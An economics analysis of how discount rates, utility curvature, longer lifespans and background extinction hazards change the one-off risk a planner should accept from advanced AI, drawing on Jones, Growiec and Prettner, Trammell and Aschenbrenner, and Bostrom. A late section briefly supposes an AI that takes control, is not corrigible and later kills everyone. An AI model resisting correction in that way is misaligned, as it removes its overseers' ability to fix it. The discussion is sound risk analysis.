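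The accompanying example uses γ = 1.5, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. Lowering the discount rate to 1% reduces the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.22%. With bounded utility, patience usually raises the value of the future without AI by a larger proportion than the value of the future with it.

The same passage mistakenly gives the acceptable risk in this example as "about 0.0028%". Their table gives 0.0028 as a fraction, which is 0.28%, and their later discussion has the correct figure.

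### Why their cutoffs are so much lower than Jones's

Even the correct figure of 0.28% is far below anything in Jones's results. It assumes 30% growth and γ = 1.5, which should justify more risk than 10% growth and γ = 2, yet Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk in the latter case. The difference comes almost entirely from the assumed value of a year of life.

Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, and the value of a year of life that this implies can be inferred from their tables. With logarithmic utility, 10% growth and ρ = 5%, the tolerated risk is 12.93%, which gives

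0.1293 = (0.10 − 0.0175)/(0.05v + 0.10), so v ≈ 10.8

In the logarithmic case, v is the natural logarithm of C, where C is today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence. C is therefore about e^10.76, or the 47,000 mentioned earlier.

For other values of the curvature γ, the same utility function gives v = (C^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ − 1). At γ = 1.5 this is 2 × (√47,000 − 1), or about 430, and at γ = 2 it is 47,000 − 1. Putting these values into the cutoff formulas reproduces Growiec and Prettner's published results, so the inference is fairly safe.

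With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption, which is high but not absurd. With γ = 2, it is worth 47,000 years of consumption. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, that is nearly $1.9 billion, compared with the $250,000 that Jones starts from. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth about $17 million to the same person.

The effect on the cutoff is enormous. For 30% growth, ordinary growth of 1.75% and ρ = 3%:

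| Curvature (γ) | Implied value of a year of life (v) | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Cutoff with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

The acceptable risk is limited by how close wellbeing already is to its upper bound. In Jones's calibration, today's wellbeing is 86% of the maximum at γ = 2 and would be 75% at γ = 1.5. In Growiec and Prettner's calibration, it is 99.998% at γ = 2 and 99.5% at γ = 1.5. When wellbeing is this close to the maximum, no technology can add enough to justify much risk. In their calibration at γ = 2, even a singularity would justify a risk of only 0.002% if the alternative were permanent stagnation.

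A less extreme subsistence level would remove most of the gap at their preferred curvature. If subsistence cost a dollar a day, v would be about 19 at γ = 1.5, and the tolerated risk in their baseline case would be about 6% instead of 0.28%. At γ = 2, v would be 109 and the tolerated risk 0.5%.

Jones's method has the opposite weakness, because it sets the zero point of wellbeing implausibly high, at $5,700 a year for γ = 2 and about $2,500 for γ = 1.5. The formula has only two free numbers, so it cannot match the observed value of life, a subsistence level of a dollar a day and a curvature of 1.5 or 2 all at once. It can match the first two if γ is about 1.1. This should not be read as an estimate of γ, but it suggests that the standard formula does not easily fit both very poor and very rich people.

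Jones's method seems better for choosing a cutoff. The gamble starts from today's living standards and success raises people above them, so the cutoff should depend on the value of life at today's standards, for which there is at least some evidence. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that a planner with γ = 1.5 should tolerate no more than 0.28% mostly reflects where they put the zero point. The direction of patience's effect does not depend on the zero point. The cutoff in their baseline case peaks at a discount rate of about 3.6% with their v and about 4.2% with v = 6.

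### What is known about curvature

Economists have not established the value of γ even to within a factor of two. Growiec and Prettner test values from 0.7 to 2 and cite Robert Hall, Raj Chetty and Fatih Guvenen in support of this range, but Hall and Chetty reach very different conclusions.

Hall (1988), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption*, found that people hardly shift their spending between years when interest rates change. He concluded that the elasticity of substitution over time is unlikely to be much above 0.1. In the standard formula this elasticity is 1/γ, so γ would have to be around 10 or more.

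Chetty (2006), in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, estimated γ from studies of labour supply. If extra money lost its value quickly, people would work much less when their wages rose, and these studies do not find this. The central estimate is about 1, and values above 2 are hard to reconcile with how people behave.

Greater patience raises the acceptable extinction risk at γ = 1 but lowers it at γ = 10. In the 10% growth example, a planner with γ = 1 and a discount rate of ρ = 2% accepts an extinction risk of up to 36%, and more as ρ falls. At γ = 10 the cutoff is 0.14%, and it declines as ρ falls below about 40%.

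One reason for the conflict may be that the studies measure different things. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, a talk on how new kinds of goods affect wellbeing, the economist Philip Trammell points out that the standard formula uses one number, γ, for both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time. People seem to dislike risk more. They hold safe bonds although shares pay much better, as if γ were high, but they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, as if γ were low. Hall's finding does not fit this pattern, since it suggests a strong dislike of uneven consumption. Growiec and Prettner raise a related doubt about their own method, which assumes that the way individuals spread consumption over their lives also determines how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

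Better estimates of this kind wouldn't settle whether wellbeing has a ceiling, because they all come from people choosing between levels of consumption that differ by a modest factor. An estimate of γ therefore describes how quickly extra money loses value around the incomes people now have. After 50 years of 10% growth, people would consume almost 150 times as much as today, so the claim that wellbeing has a ceiling and the claim that it has none are both extrapolations far beyond current incomes.

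Jones prefers bounded utility more because of what unbounded utility implies than because of measured behaviour. If utility is unbounded, a planner should accept near-certain extinction for a small chance of infinite consumption, which is very hard to believe. That is a reason to doubt unbounded utility at extreme incomes, but it does not show how far the ceiling on utility is above today's wellbeing.

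### What is known about the value of a year of life

The evidence on v is better, and less depends on it. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that the US government generally values a statistical life at $10 million when it sets health, safety and environmental rules. Jones calculates that, at this value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

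In *Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2024) found a lower average for the same ratio, nearly 3, across countries since 1960. They needed the ratio to add population growth to measures of economic progress. The formula predicts a lower average if γ is 1 or more, because v then rises with income and most of those countries were much poorer than the United States is today.

For γ = 2, 10% growth and ρ = 2%, the cutoff is 8.7% when v is 3, 6.3% when it is 4.5, 4.9% when it is 6 and 3.1% when it is 10. The discount rate at which the cutoff peaks stays close to 5% throughout. So within this range, v affects the acceptable risk but barely affects whether patience raises or lowers it.

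A newer use of the same data is more troubling for the bounded model. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) try to measure how much lifetime wellbeing has changed without assuming any particular relation between wellbeing and consumption. They combine the value of a statistical life, which gives the worth of staying alive in dollars, with interest rates, which carry information about how much wellbeing a dollar buys at different dates. They find that lifetime wellbeing in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while the standard formulas imply that it roughly doubled.

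If the larger figure is right, the model with γ = 2 and v = 6 describes a strange moment in history, in which wellbeing has multiplied by five within one lifetime but can never rise by more than another sixth of its present level. The figure may well be wrong. Trammell and Jones warn that it is sensitive to the interest rate, and with a rate four percentage points higher than theirs, lifetime wellbeing would appear to have fallen by more than half since 1940. The method is therefore weak evidence for a distant ceiling, but it shows that the conventional calculation is not the only way to read the data.

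### New goods and a rising ceiling

Trammell offers a reason why wellbeing might grow by more than the standard formula implies. In a society whose only consumption good was horses, economists would probably find that more horses make people better off, but only up to a limit. Yet a middle-class person today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else, because no number of horses could make up for the lack of modern medicine. The limit those economists found would apply only to the wellbeing that horses can provide.

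In Trammell's model, people spread their consumption C equally over N kinds of goods, and the wellbeing from each kind is bounded. Total wellbeing is N times the wellbeing from consuming C/N of a single kind, so its ceiling is proportional to N. More of the same goods brings people closer to the ceiling, and new kinds of goods raise it. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) restates the argument with an economy that starts with food and later gains string quartets.

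The argument applies only to goods that are different enough from the old ones. A loaf of bread twice the usual size adds nothing that two ordinary loaves don't. Growth models have long included new products, but they usually treat them as close substitutes for existing ones, so enough of the old goods can always replace the new. In the abstract of a paper on the subject, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell concludes that growth models typically understate how much growth improves people's lives.

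A rising ceiling does not necessarily change the effect of patience. What matters is whether the risky technology makes the ceiling rise faster. Adding Trammell's product range to the example with γ = 2, v = 6 and growth of 2% or 10% gives these cutoffs:

| Effective discount rate (ρ) | Fixed range of goods | Range grows 0.5% a year either way | Range grows 0.5% a year without AI, 1% with it |
|---|---|---|---|
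| 5% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 17% |
| 3% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 25% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 37% |
| 1.5% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 53% |

If new kinds of goods arrive at the same pace in both futures, patience still lowers the cutoff over this range, because the two utility ceilings rise together and fast growth again only brings utility close to its ceiling sooner. But if AI speeds up the arrival of new goods by half a percentage point a year, the gap between the ceilings keeps growing forever. Patience then raises the cutoff steeply, and at ρ = 1% or below the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction, much as with γ below 1.

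The bounded result is therefore more fragile than it first appears, because it requires both futures to have the same ceiling on utility. A difference of half a percentage point is far too small to rule out in advance, and growth statistics would not reveal it. Trammell shows that an economy can invent more kinds of goods and make people better off while its measured growth slows, because the new goods take a large share of spending and their output grows slowly.

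Trammell's talk also suggests a way to estimate how fast the range of goods has been growing. If people expect new things to spend money on, they have a reason to save for a richer future even though they dislike risk today. Suppose that choices about risk imply a curvature of 2 and choices about saving imply 1. If consumption grows at 2% a year, the range of goods would then have to grow at 2% × (1 − 1/2) = 1% a year. But habit or a wish to keep up with other people's spending could produce the same gap between the two measures, and Trammell does not claim that new goods are the main explanation.

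This argument also has limits. In the model, the ten-thousandth kind of good raises the ceiling on utility by as much as the second did. If later inventions add less and less, the ceiling levels off. And if an economy without AI would eventually invent the same things, AI only brings them sooner, and a sufficiently patient planner again refuses almost any risk. For the cutoff for acceptable risk to stay well above zero, AI has to lead to goods that people would otherwise never have had. If it left humanity with 10% more kinds of goods forever, the cutoff for a planner with γ = 2 would approach 9% as the discount rate fell to zero.

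## When success also lengthens lives or lowers other dangers

Bounded utility limits the wellbeing one year can bring, but not how many years people live or how long humanity lasts. If advanced AI cured diseases or prevented wars and pandemics, it would add years, many of them far in the future. A patient planner values those years more than an impatient one does, so patience can raise the acceptable risk again, even when γ is well above 1.

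### The value of a lower hazard rate

Suppose wellbeing is at the same level u every year and people face a constant hazard rate h, either of personal death or of human extinction. The future is then worth

V = ∫ e^(−ρt) × e^(−ht) × u dt = u/(ρ + h)

In the earlier calculations, ρ could include every hazard because both futures had the same ones. Here success changes h, so ρ covers only the remaining reasons for discounting. If the hazard rate is h0 without the technology and h1 after success, the cutoff is

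δ* = 1 − (ρ + h1)/(ρ + h0) = (h0 − h1)/(ρ + h0)

The level of wellbeing cancels out, so the cutoff does not depend on γ or on how rich people are. A lower ρ always raises the cutoff, because ρ appears only in the denominator.

Take a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% that success would cut to 0.01%. The table compares this gain with the gain from faster growth alone (γ = 2, v = 6, growth of 10% instead of 2%):

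| Discount rate (ρ) | Faster growth only | Lower extinction risk only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 8.2% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 45% | 46% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 90% | 90% |

Growth and survival matter about equally at ordinary discount rates, but at very low rates the cutoff depends almost entirely on survival. Humanity can expect to last 1,000 years at the higher hazard rate and 10,000 years at the lower one. Without discounting, a 10% chance of the longer expectancy is worth as much as the certainty of the shorter one, so the cutoff is 90%.

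The duration rule gives the same direction if each year's wellbeing is weighted by the chance of surviving to that year. At ρ = 0.1%, the average date of wellbeing is 500 years away without the technology and 909 years away with it. The future without the technology is never worth more than 1,000 years of wellbeing, however patient the planner becomes, because extinction will probably cut it short.

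### Longer lives in Jones's model

Jones applies this reasoning to personal mortality. An AI that could raise growth to 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease, so he lets success halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. This doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, because people are more likely to be alive to enjoy later years:

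| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Singularity, same mortality | Singularity, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives account for nearly all of the acceptable risk. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, the cutoff at γ = 2 would still be 26%. Also raising growth to 10% would add only three percentage points, and infinite consumption would add about one more.

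Jones explains this by saying that lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". By taking the gamble, the planner accepts a chance of death in return for a lower death rate. Higher consumption matters only through the utility it provides, and when utility is bounded, even a large gain in consumption may add very little. In his simpler model, the chance of surviving T years depends only on the sum of the yearly extinction risk and the yearly death rate, so a fall in one can fully offset a rise in the other.

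Jones then lowers the discount rate. He writes b for the birth rate and reduces time preference minus the birth rate, ρ − b, from 1% to −0.45%. With γ = 2 and a singularity, the cutoff without any mortality gain falls to 3.1%, as before, but with the gain it rises from 30% to 91%. Filling in the values on either side shows how the two cases move apart:

| Time preference minus birth rate | Cutoff, same mortality | Cutoff, half the mortality |
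|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.5% | 21% |
| 1% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 0% | 4.8% | 52% |
| −0.25% | 3.9% | 68% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91% |

In the bottom row, the effective discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. Constant wellbeing is then worth as much as 182 undiscounted years of it without AI and 2,000 with AI. The formula for constant wellbeing puts the highest acceptable risk at 1 − 0.05/0.55, or 91%, so the singularity contributes almost nothing to the result. The result is also nearly the same at γ = 3.

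### How much of the result comes from population growth

Jones notices a possible problem with the 91% figure. He holds the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever. If the birth rate is 1%, the population is stable without AI and grows by 0.5% a year with it. At an effective discount rate of 0.05%, the average date of the prize is 2,000 years away, and by then the population would be 22,000 times its present size. The planner accepts a 91% risk mostly for the sake of these additional people.

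Jones answers with a different example. Suppose the number of births each year is fixed, everyone lives for a set number of years at constant wellbeing, and the planner does not discount. Doubling lifespans eventually doubles the population, which then stops growing. Total wellbeing also doubles, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%.

The example supports his claim that longer lives can justify large risks. It does not support a figure as high as 91%, and it leaves open what happens at discount rates above zero. With a fixed number of births, every life gains value in the same proportion whenever it begins, so the cutoff for the whole of society is again (h0 − h1)/(ρ + h0), where ρ is now pure time preference alone. A third possibility is that the population stays constant, perhaps because people who live longer have fewer children. Here are the cutoffs for halving mortality from 1%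 to 0.5%, with constant wellbeing and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing:

| Pure time preference | Constant birth rate | Constant number of births | Constant population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| 1% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.55% | 91% | 32% | 0% |
| 0.1% | any risk short of certainty | 45% | 0% |

In the singularity case at γ = 2, switching from a constant birth rate to a constant number of births lowers the acceptable risk from Jones's 91% to 34%. Greater patience still raises it, but never above 50%.

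If the population is constant, the same number of people are alive each year whether lives are long or short. The planner then gains nothing from longer lives, and the cutoff returns to the level that faster growth alone can justify. The same is true of a planner who cares only about average wellbeing in each year. This seems to leave out the clear benefit to people who would otherwise have died, because a planner who adds up wellbeing does not mind replacing one person with another who is equally happy.

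Replacement also weakens the claim that personal mortality and extinction can be measured in the same units. Since births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, Growiec and Prettner argue that people may accept more personal risk than humanity should. They cite research suggesting that evolution favours greater caution about dangers that strike everyone at once. A fall in the extinction hazard itself still benefits a planner under all three assumptions about population.

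### The choice for people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes a person-affecting view, which considers only people who already exist. On this view, there is no reason to count new people as compensation for those who die. Bostrom objects to comparing AI development with Russian roulette, because people who refuse AI will still die of ageing and disease, so refusing does not make them safe as it would in the game. About 170,000 people die every day.

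His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. The gamble lengthens expected life if

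(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. Bostrom also allows life after success to be better than life now. If q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after success, the cutoff becomes 1 − (q0 × h1)/(q1 × h0). Doubling the quality of life raises the cutoff only from 97% to just under 99%, since a 35-fold gain in length already justifies almost any risk.

The calculation gives a year in the distant future the same weight as next year. Applying the hazard formula with h0 = 1/40 and h1 = 1/1,400 shows how much depends on this. The last column uses a more modest case that Bostrom also considers, in which success adds only 20 years:

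| Discount rate | Cutoff with 1,400 years of life | Cutoff with 60 years of life |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 33% |
| 1% | 69% | 24% |
| 3% | 44% | 15% |
| 5% | 32% | 11% |

At a 3% discount rate, the later centuries of a 1,400-year life have almost no weight, so the whole life is worth only about 33 years of present wellbeing. This lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. More patient individuals accept more risk, for the same reason that a more patient planner does in Jones's model.

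The 44% cutoff may still be too high, because a constant hazard rate implies that many people die soon and a few live for a very long time, while in reality most deaths come late in life. If everyone had exactly 40 years left, then at a 3% discount rate the future without AI would be worth 23 years of present wellbeing instead of 18, and the cutoff would be 28%. Since the number of years people have left varies widely with age, a realistic figure probably lies between 28% and 44%. Older people would accept more risk than younger people.

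Bostrom leaves future generations out of the calculation. He describes his approach as one of several lenses and says a comprehensive evaluation is out of reach. The effect of including future generations on the cutoff depends on whether births or population stays constant. If the number of births stayed constant and every future person lived 1,400 years instead of 73, a planner who did not discount would still accept a 95% risk, but the population would have to grow to 19 times its size. If the population stayed constant, longer lives would justify no extinction risk at all. The 97% cutoff therefore reflects the interests of people alive now and is a poor guide to what someone who also cares about later people should accept.

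### A comparison with surgery

Bostrom compares the choice to one facing a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient has perhaps several months to live, with a small but growing risk of death each day. An operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years of life.

In 1978, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker studied a similar choice, between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave patients a better chance of being alive five years later, but some died from the operation, a risk that radiation avoided. Patients who put a high value on the next few years could therefore reasonably prefer radiation, even though a doctor who looked only at five-year survival would recommend surgery.

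Discounting has the same effect in the hazard formula. Suppose a patient would live three years on average after radiation and six years after a successful operation. Without discounting, the patient should accept an operative risk of up to 50%. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the limit falls to 38%, and at 30% it falls to 26%. A patient who cares more about later years accepts more immediate danger, which few people would call reckless.

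The comparison with surgery fits Bostrom's person-affecting view better than the view of a planner who values the whole human future. When an operation fails, the patient dies but everyone else lives on, including the patient's children. The patient also decides only for themselves and can refuse the operation.

### Existing dangers and new ones

For humanity as a whole, the nearest equivalent of an untreated illness is an existing risk of extinction. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of risk, using terms from an earlier book by Bostrom. A state risk, such as the danger from asteroids, comes from remaining in a vulnerable situation and builds up over time. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. In this report's notation, a state risk is a hazard rate and a transition risk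 is the one-off risk δ.

Jones's growth model has a transition risk but no state risk of extinction, so a planner who refuses AI keeps humanity safe forever. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner reject this assumption and argue that stagnation is not safe if any risky technology already exists. The amount of growth that minimises total risk is then typically above zero and may be high.

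The earlier draft, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), contains the simplest version of their argument. In this version, the yearly extinction risk depends only on the current level of technology. If technology stops advancing, the risk stays at its present level forever, and however small it is, extinction eventually becomes certain. If technology advances, humanity may reach a level at which the risk is close to zero. Faster progress then lowers the total risk by shortening the time humanity spends at each dangerous level.

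For example, suppose the yearly extinction risk is 0.1% for the next 50 years, then 0.3% for another 50 years as new weapons spread, and then zero once defences catch up. Doubling the speed of progress halves the length of both dangerous periods:

| Chance that humanity is still alive | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| After 25 years | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| After 50 years | 95% | 90% |
| After 100 years | 82% | 90% |
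| In the long run | 82% | 90% |

Double speed looks worse at first because the more dangerous period arrives sooner, but it looks better from about year 67 onwards. An impatient planner who cared mainly about the next half-century might slow progress down, while a patient one would speed it up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) also observe, in slides for a January 2025 talk, that it is concern for the short term that can justify slowing technology.

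Faster progress helps in this way only if the danger eventually goes away. To explain why it might, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption to buy safety. In this version, new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless the planner spends more on safety. At first the planner spends nothing, because people are poor and want the extra consumption. As they grow richer, spending on safety rises, much as health spending does in Hall and Jones's account, and the danger eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern proposed for pollution.

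How fast the hazard rate falls depends on γ, the curvature of utility. Once the planner starts to spend on safety, the wellbeing from 1% more consumption must stay proportional to the hazard rate multiplied by the value of the future. With γ above 1, that extra wellbeing shrinks as consumption grows, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling. The hazard rate must therefore fall towards zero, and it does so fast enough to give humanity some chance of surviving forever. With γ of 1 or less, the hazard rate falls too slowly or not at all, and extinction is eventually certain. Bounded utility therefore makes a rich society willing to pay for safety as well as unwilling to gamble for more consumption.

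In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5 and both the discount rate and growth at 2%. They choose the other parameters so that the extinction risk is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall about 25 years from now. Humanity then has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points, a gain small enough that a one-off risk of just over 1% would cancel it.

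In the model, a permanent increase in the level of technology affects safety spending in much the same way as a proportional cut in the discount rate, because both make the future more valuable relative to present consumption. Even a fairly impatient society may therefore become cautious as it gets richer.

Transition risks, which arise when people first develop a technology, complicate the case for speed. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, developing the same technologies sooner does not change the total risk, and only stopping avoids it. If running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence, faster progress increases the total. The safest growth rate may then be limited, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage of the 2025 version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

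Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also concerns speeding up all technology at once, and speeding up vaccines while slowing the engineering of pathogens should do better. The result assumes, too, that safety policy responds well. If safety measures improve only as time passes, faster technology can advance too quickly for them and make extinction certain where survival had been possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their argument does not count against regulating risky technologies, because stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the world safer in their model.

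Models of a general acceleration fit poorly with an AI that might kill everyone at once, because such an AI is a single technology with a large transition risk of its own. The case for accepting that risk depends on how much state risk the AI would remove.

### How much danger AI could remove

Growiec and Prettner think the state risk is far too small to justify the gamble. They accept that AI might reduce other dangers by designing vaccines, enforcing nuclear disarmament or helping people settle other planets, but it might also increase them, for instance by designing deadly pathogens. They estimate that humanity could expect to last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100. They expect AI without guaranteed alignment to shorten it to decades.

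The hazard formula shows when the size of the background danger matters. Suppose success removed that danger completely and had no other benefit:

| Extinction risk per year without AI | Cutoff at ρ = 2% | Cutoff at ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8% | 50% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1.6% | 25% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.006% | 0.1% |

The top row is the 0.1% that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, following the economist Nicholas Stern. The next two rows correspond to 300,000 years divided by 100 and by 10. The bottom row is an upper limit for natural dangers alone, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from a study of how long mammal species survive and how often natural catastrophes occur.

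Growiec and Prettner's reply is strong at ordinary discount rates. A planner with ρ = 2% would accept a risk of at most a few percent to remove any of these dangers. The reply weakens as ρ falls, and when ρ is far below the background hazard rate, the size of that hazard no longer affects how much risk the planner would accept. A planner who did not discount would accept almost any risk to remove even the smallest permanent danger, since without AI that danger would eventually end humanity.

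Their comparison of lifespans also mixes a one-time danger with a continuing one. An immediate extinction risk of 10%, followed by safety, reduces humanity's expected lifespan by only 10%. To reduce it from 3,000 years to 30, the immediate risk would have to be 99%, or AI would have to remain dangerous for as long as it existed. Growiec and Prettner do expect the danger to continue, which is a reason to doubt that success would lower the total hazard rate.

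Another weakness of the very high cutoffs at low discount rates is that they depend on the background danger lasting forever without AI. Suppose instead that a yearly risk of 0.1% would end after a century anyway, and that AI would end it immediately. The cutoff is then 4.2% at ρ = 2% and 9.1% at ρ = 0.1%. Patience still raises the cutoff, but never above 9.5%, the total extinction risk over the century that success would remove.

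More generally, let S0 and S1 be the chances of long-term survival without AI and after success. If wellbeing eventually reaches the same level in both futures, the cutoff approaches 1 − S0/S1 as the discount rate falls to zero. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, S0 is 65%, so a very patient planner would accept a one-off risk of up to 35% for an AI that made humanity perfectly safe, and less for one that left some danger. The growth in wealth that makes their optimism about technology plausible also makes the future without AI safer.

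The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall at all. Many writers believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a brief period of high risk before lasting safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge Thorstad's point that people mostly assert this without a strong defence. *Summary* (Harris, 2023) describes a paper in which Thorstad challenges the idea that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. If the yearly risk stays high whatever people do, humanity can't expect a very long future, so there is less to gain from avoiding any single catastrophe.

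Persistent danger makes extinction now a smaller loss, because extinction would probably come before long anyway. But it also removes the survival benefit, so the planner can gain only from faster growth. For a planner with γ = 2 and no pure time preference, the yearly extinction risk then acts as the discount rate, and the cutoff is the same as for faster growth alone, which is 3.5% if that risk is 1% a year and 0.5% if it is 0.1%. To accept a one-off risk of 45% or 90%, the planner has to believe that AI would make humanity much safer for a very long time and that nothing else would.

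## When the danger comes later or never ends

The cutoffs for a one-off risk assume that AI either kills everyone at the moment of the choice or never kills anyone. Growiec and Prettner think the danger could also come much later. An AI might share human goals when it takes control but not be corrigible, so people could not change its goals if those goals later turned out to be wrong. It might take away something people need to live, such as oxygen or fresh water, once it had the technology. Or it might stop working after people came to depend on machines they no longer understood.

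With logarithmic utility, a patient planner is more willing than an impatient one to accept an immediate risk, but can be less willing if the danger comes later.

### Certain extinction at a later date

Suppose AI brings fast growth for T years and then certainly kills everyone. Growiec and Prettner calculate the earliest date of extinction that would leave a planner no worse off than endless growth of 1.75% without AI. With logarithmic utility, the dates in years from now are:

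| Growth with AI | ρ = 5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63 | 92 | 209 | 754 |
| 10% | 47 | 68 | 145 | 489 |
| 20% | 36 | 50 | 104 | 331 |
| 30% | 30 | 42 | 85 | 267 |
| 40% | 27 | 37 | 74 | 229 |

A more patient planner requires a later date in every row. Immediate extinction destroys the whole future for any planner, but extinction in 30 years spares the years an impatient planner values most. Without AI, the years after the first 30 make up 23% of the value of the future at ρ = 5% and 97% at ρ = 0.2%. The impatient planner gives up that 23% in return for 30 years of 30% growth, which makes people about 8,000 times richer before they die.

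Faster growth adds (g1 − g0)/ρ² to the value of the future, and extinction at date T removes everything that the fast path would have provided afterwards. The planner is indifferent when the two are equal, which simplifies to

e^(−ρT) × [ρ(v + g1T) + g1] = g1 − g0

The term v + g1T is the level of wellbeing in the year of extinction. Growiec and Prettner's other results imply a v of about 10.8, and with that value this equation reproduces their dates.

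Bounded utility makes the acceptable extinction dates much later. With γ = 1.5, 30% growth and ρ = 3%, the planner accepts certain extinction only if it is at least 196 years away. At ρ = 0.2%, it must be at least 3,567 years away. Since wellbeing is then close to its ceiling throughout, extinction after T years destroys a share e^(−ρT) of the future's value. At ρ = 3% and T = 196, this share is 0.28%, the same as the largest immediate risk this planner tolerates. The date therefore also depends on where Growiec and Prettner put the zero point of wellbeing. With v = 6, it would be 63 years away.

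With γ = 0.7, patience has an even more extreme effect. At ρ = 1%, the planner accepts any immediate risk short of certainty in return for 30% growth, and also accepts certain extinction in 36 years. At ρ = 0.2%, the planner rejects certain extinction at any date, because the future without AI has infinite value and any future that ends has finite value.

These results are a reason to distrust high discount rates as a guide to human survival. In *The Further Future* (1983), the philosopher Derek Parfit objects that at a discount rate of 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The ratio is nearer 300 million, but the objection is just as strong. Parfit grants that a distant danger may be less likely to kill, because people may find a countermeasure in the meantime. That justifies lowering the probability of the deaths, but not giving them less weight if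 they happen. A planner who expects people to find a way of correcting the AI should likewise lower the estimated chance of extinction and keep ρ unchanged.

The share of consumption a planner would give up to prevent a later extinction is just as sensitive to ρ. Growiec and Prettner consider certain extinction a century from now, with logarithmic utility and 30% growth. A planner would give up 27% of consumption every year forever to prevent it if ρ = 5%, and 92% if ρ = 3%.

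### A possible extinction in 50 years

A later danger need not be certain. Growiec and Prettner also combine a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction with a larger chance that an uncorrectable AI kills everyone after 50 years. If neither happens, fast growth continues forever. With logarithmic utility, the largest acceptable chance of the later extinction is:

| Growth with AI | ρ = 5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.2% |
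|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 33% | 29% | 47% |
| 10% | 100% | 65% | 53% | 69% |
| 20% | 100% | 99% | 74% | 84% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 89% |

Where the table shows 100%, the planner would go ahead even if extinction after 50 years were certain. As the planner becomes more patient, the acceptable chance of extinction falls and then rises.

The immediate risk is too small to matter here, so a simple formula gives almost the same numbers. For a possible extinction at date T, the largest acceptable chance is

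e^(ρT) × (g1 − g0)/[ρ(v + g1T) + g1]

When T is zero, this is the earlier formula for δ*. The first factor reflects how much the delay reduces the weight of the loss, and it shrinks as the planner becomes more patient. The second factor grows with patience, just as δ* does under logarithmic utility. For 30% growth and a danger 50 years away:

- At ρ = 5%, the factors are 12.2 and 17.8%. Their product is over 200%, so even certain extinction is acceptable.
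- At ρ = 1%, they are 1.65 and 50.7%, which gives 84%.
- At ρ = 0.2%, they are 1.11 and 80.4%, which gives 89%.

The effect of patience reverses at ρ = v/[T(v + g1T)], which is about 0.8% for 30% growth and 1.6% for 5% growth. If the danger were 200 years away instead of 50, the turning point for 30% growth would be below 0.1%. For dangers that distant, more patience makes almost any planner stricter.

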